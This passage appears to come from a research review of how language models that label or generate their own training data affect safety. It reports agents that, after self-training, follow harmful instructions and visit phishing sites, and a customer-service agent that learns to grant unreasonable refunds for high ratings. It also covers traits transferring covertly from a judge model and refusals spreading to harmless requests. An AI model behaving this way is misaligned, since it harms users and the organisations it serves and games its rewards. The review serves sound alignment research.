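The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Human or reference labels |
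|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: which answer is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA: whether an answer is true | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K: whether a solution is correct | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |

On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one person per pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead is therefore over individual crowdworkers, and it might not beat carefully checked human labels. The answers also came from an existing dataset, so the trial tested labelling but not the rest of the loop.

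ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. This seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' finding that length-based errors do more damage than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels more closely match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels do not disrupt learning much, but they are also ones the model already tends to make.

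A test designed to show where ICM fails used an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A written principle could state the preference, but that would be an external signal. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, with the pre-trained model as the prior, and classes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. On this account, ICM draws its standard for a good answer from pre-training. Human writing commonly includes ideas such as honesty but may not include a developer's unusual policy.

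The check for contradictions was essential on Alpaca. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which a model can predict perfectly. Majority-vote training can collapse in a similar way.

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs for a reward model, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scorer was the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, so shared preferences could have contributed to the result. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

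### Whose answers make up the pairs

The source of the answers can matter as much as the source of the labels. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The main measure counts an attack as successful if GPT-4o gives the response the worst of five harm ratings. A cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrases. The table averages the results over the six models.

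| Training pairs | Successful attacks, GPT-4o rating | Successful attacks, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Human-labelled pairs from the dataset | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst answers from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 54% |

A separate reward model picked the best and worst answers in the last two rows, so comparing them isolates the effect of who wrote the answers. GPT-4o rated all six models safer after training on their own answers than on the mixed pool, although each rate comes from only 100 responses. The mixed pool did at least as well for every model on the keyword measure. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, since a reply can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Still, the evidence that a model's own answers work better than a mixed pool is weaker than the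 evidence that they work better than pairs with GPT-4o's answers. Scores on five general benchmarks hardly differed across the sources.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results with GPT-4o's answers to stylistic cues. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected answers almost perfectly. The model could therefore learn to distinguish GPT-4o's style from its own without learning much about safety. Models were safest after training on pairs that were moderately hard for the classifier to separate.

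The researchers did not identify the cues, but they tested three candidates on a similar set that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own. The attack success rate on that set was 51%. It fell to 49% when the answers were matched for length, rose to 53% when they were matched for relevance to the prompt, and rose to 60% when formatting marks were removed.

The labelling rule could be another cause. The models had already trained on safety demonstrations, so some of their own answers were probably refusals. A rule that always prefers GPT-4o's answer would reject these too. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates fall sharply after DPO on pairs where both answers were often refusals. *More is Less* does not test this explanation. Its evidence favours answers that a model writes itself, but an outside reward model chose the labels, so it does not show that the model could label them safely.

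### Safety ahead of helpfulness

A judge that combines safety and helpfulness into one score may accept a dangerous answer because it is useful. In Self-Priority Alignment (SPA), Huang, Wang and Zhang have the model score its answers separately for each quality. SPA always ranks the answer with the higher safety score first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. For example, it ranks an answer that scores 9 for safety and 4 for helpfulness above one that scores 8 for safety and 9 for helpfulness, even though the first answer's total is four points lower.

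The model also writes a refined answer after seeing its earlier attempts and their scores. SPA keeps a prompt only if the refined answer beats all the others on both measures, so many of its pairs require no trade-off. The loss gives more weight to pairs whose total scores differ more.

The table gives GPT-4o's scores out of ten for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after one round. The model trained on only 300 prompts for each harmlessness dataset and 400 for honesty.

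| Training data → test data | Harmlessness or honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF → SafeRLHF | 9.62 → 9.90 | 5.23 → 7.14 |
| WildGuard → WildGuard | 8.22 → 8.85 | 6.09 → 6.22 |
| HoneSet → HoneSet (honesty) | 6.30 → 7.75 | 7.75 → 7.83 |
| SafeRLHF → WildGuard | 8.22 → 9.29 | 6.11 → 5.26 |

Both scores rose when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset. In the last row, the model became safer but less helpful on prompts from another dataset. Refusals may have spread to harmless requests, as they did in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but average scores cannot confirm this. SPA also relies on written definitions of the qualities and on the starting model's instruction tuning.

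A related method begins with a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. In *SIGMA*, Gatys and Cheng (2026) trained a model on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in which the model scored its own answers against rubrics. They tested it as an agent on multi-step tasks. Its harmfulness score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. Its score fell from 79.1 to 3.8 on Agentic Misalignment, which uses scenarios where an agent may act against the organisation it works for. The improvement therefore extended beyond the format of the training data, but its size depended heavily on the test.

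### Safety lost while learning something else

A loop can also weaken safety even when none of its labels concern safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Absolute-Zero, in which one model sets itself coding tasks and learns to solve them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models this way for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, and this share trended downwards.

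All the self-trained models tested became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Xu and colleagues found that scores can change without any training, so a trend over repeated measurements is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after difference.

These models did not train on preference pairs, so the losses do not measure how often a self-labelled loop harms safety. Forgetting is a likely explanation for the losses. In a separate experiment, a computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but afterwards it followed the instructions and was no longer cautious about such sites. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety, so a before-and-after comparison does not show whether self-made tasks make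 the problem worse.

Agents that learn from stored experiences, without changing their parameters, can lose safety more suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent remained stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Shao and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate such failures by telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules.

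### A judge's traits in its scores

A judge can also influence a policy through text that seems unrelated to values. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, write lists of invented words or numbers. Another copy of the same model acted as the judge, scoring each list by the log-likelihood it assigned to the text. Before training, the researchers gave the judge a preference for one animal, by instruction or fine-tuning. The policy's training used only its own lists and their scores, and any list containing the animal's name received the lowest reward in its group.

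Let $B$ measure how strongly the policy favours the judge's animal over another animal in its answers. One small GRPO step changes it by about

$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i).$$

Here $A(c_i)$ is the normalised score of list $c_i$, and $k(c_i)$ is the overlap between the gradient that makes the list more likely and the gradient that raises $B$. This is the same kind of transfer that the kernel describes. A list of numbers can strengthen a preference for elephants if the judge scores the list slightly higher and the two gradients overlap.

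After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared each policy with one whose judge preferred a different animal. They found clear transfer in 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals, after correcting for the number of tests. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%, and the animal the policy named in sampled answers hardly changed. When both policies trained on the average of the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared in both combinations tested, although the policies changed just as much overall.

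Replacing the scores with ranks did not detectably reduce the transfer. This matters for preference pairs, which also keep only the order of the answers. The researchers detected no transfer when the judges came from the other model family or had 8 billion parameters. Those judges' scores still reflected the trait but favoured different lists.

They then repeated the experiment with judges whose instructions expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of the 12 combinations showed clear transfer at the last step, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. Rude and harsh judges changed how the Qwen model described its own manner, but the choices implied by its answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

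Any implication for a model that judges itself is an inference, because the judge in these experiments stayed fixed and had a trait that the policy lacked. But a self-labelled loop does use the same model as judge and policy, which is the condition under which transfer appeared. An instruction that makes the judge strict could also make it slightly harsh, and its labels could pass some of that harshness to the policy. If the updated model then judges the next round, the judge will have shifted slightly too. Repeated shifts in one direction would add up, though the reversals in two combinations suggest that they could also cancel.

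The effect could be weaker in an ordinary loop. A score out of five carries much less detail than a log-likelihood, and real answers differ in quality in ways that could outweigh a slight disposition. But the trait transferred even though it accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the scores. A judge from another model family might prevent this transfer, but it would be an external signal, and its open preferences could still influence the policy.

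### Few repeated rounds

There is very little evidence about what happens to a model's values when it labels its own preference pairs over repeated rounds. Among the trials described here, only SPA reports results for more than one round. On WildGuard, a second round raised Llama's helpfulness score from 6.22 to 6.49 with the same prompts and to 6.35 with new ones. Further rounds added little. These results cover one model and one test set, and another language model assigned the scores.

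Wang, Li and colleagues cite two 2026 studies reporting that safety declined over time in related systems. In one, an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety training. In the other, an agent's accumulated experiences together weakened its limits. The title of *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar claim about models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs.

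Stable scores over two rounds would not rule out such a decline, since R-Zero's accuracy in maths began to fall only after round 4.
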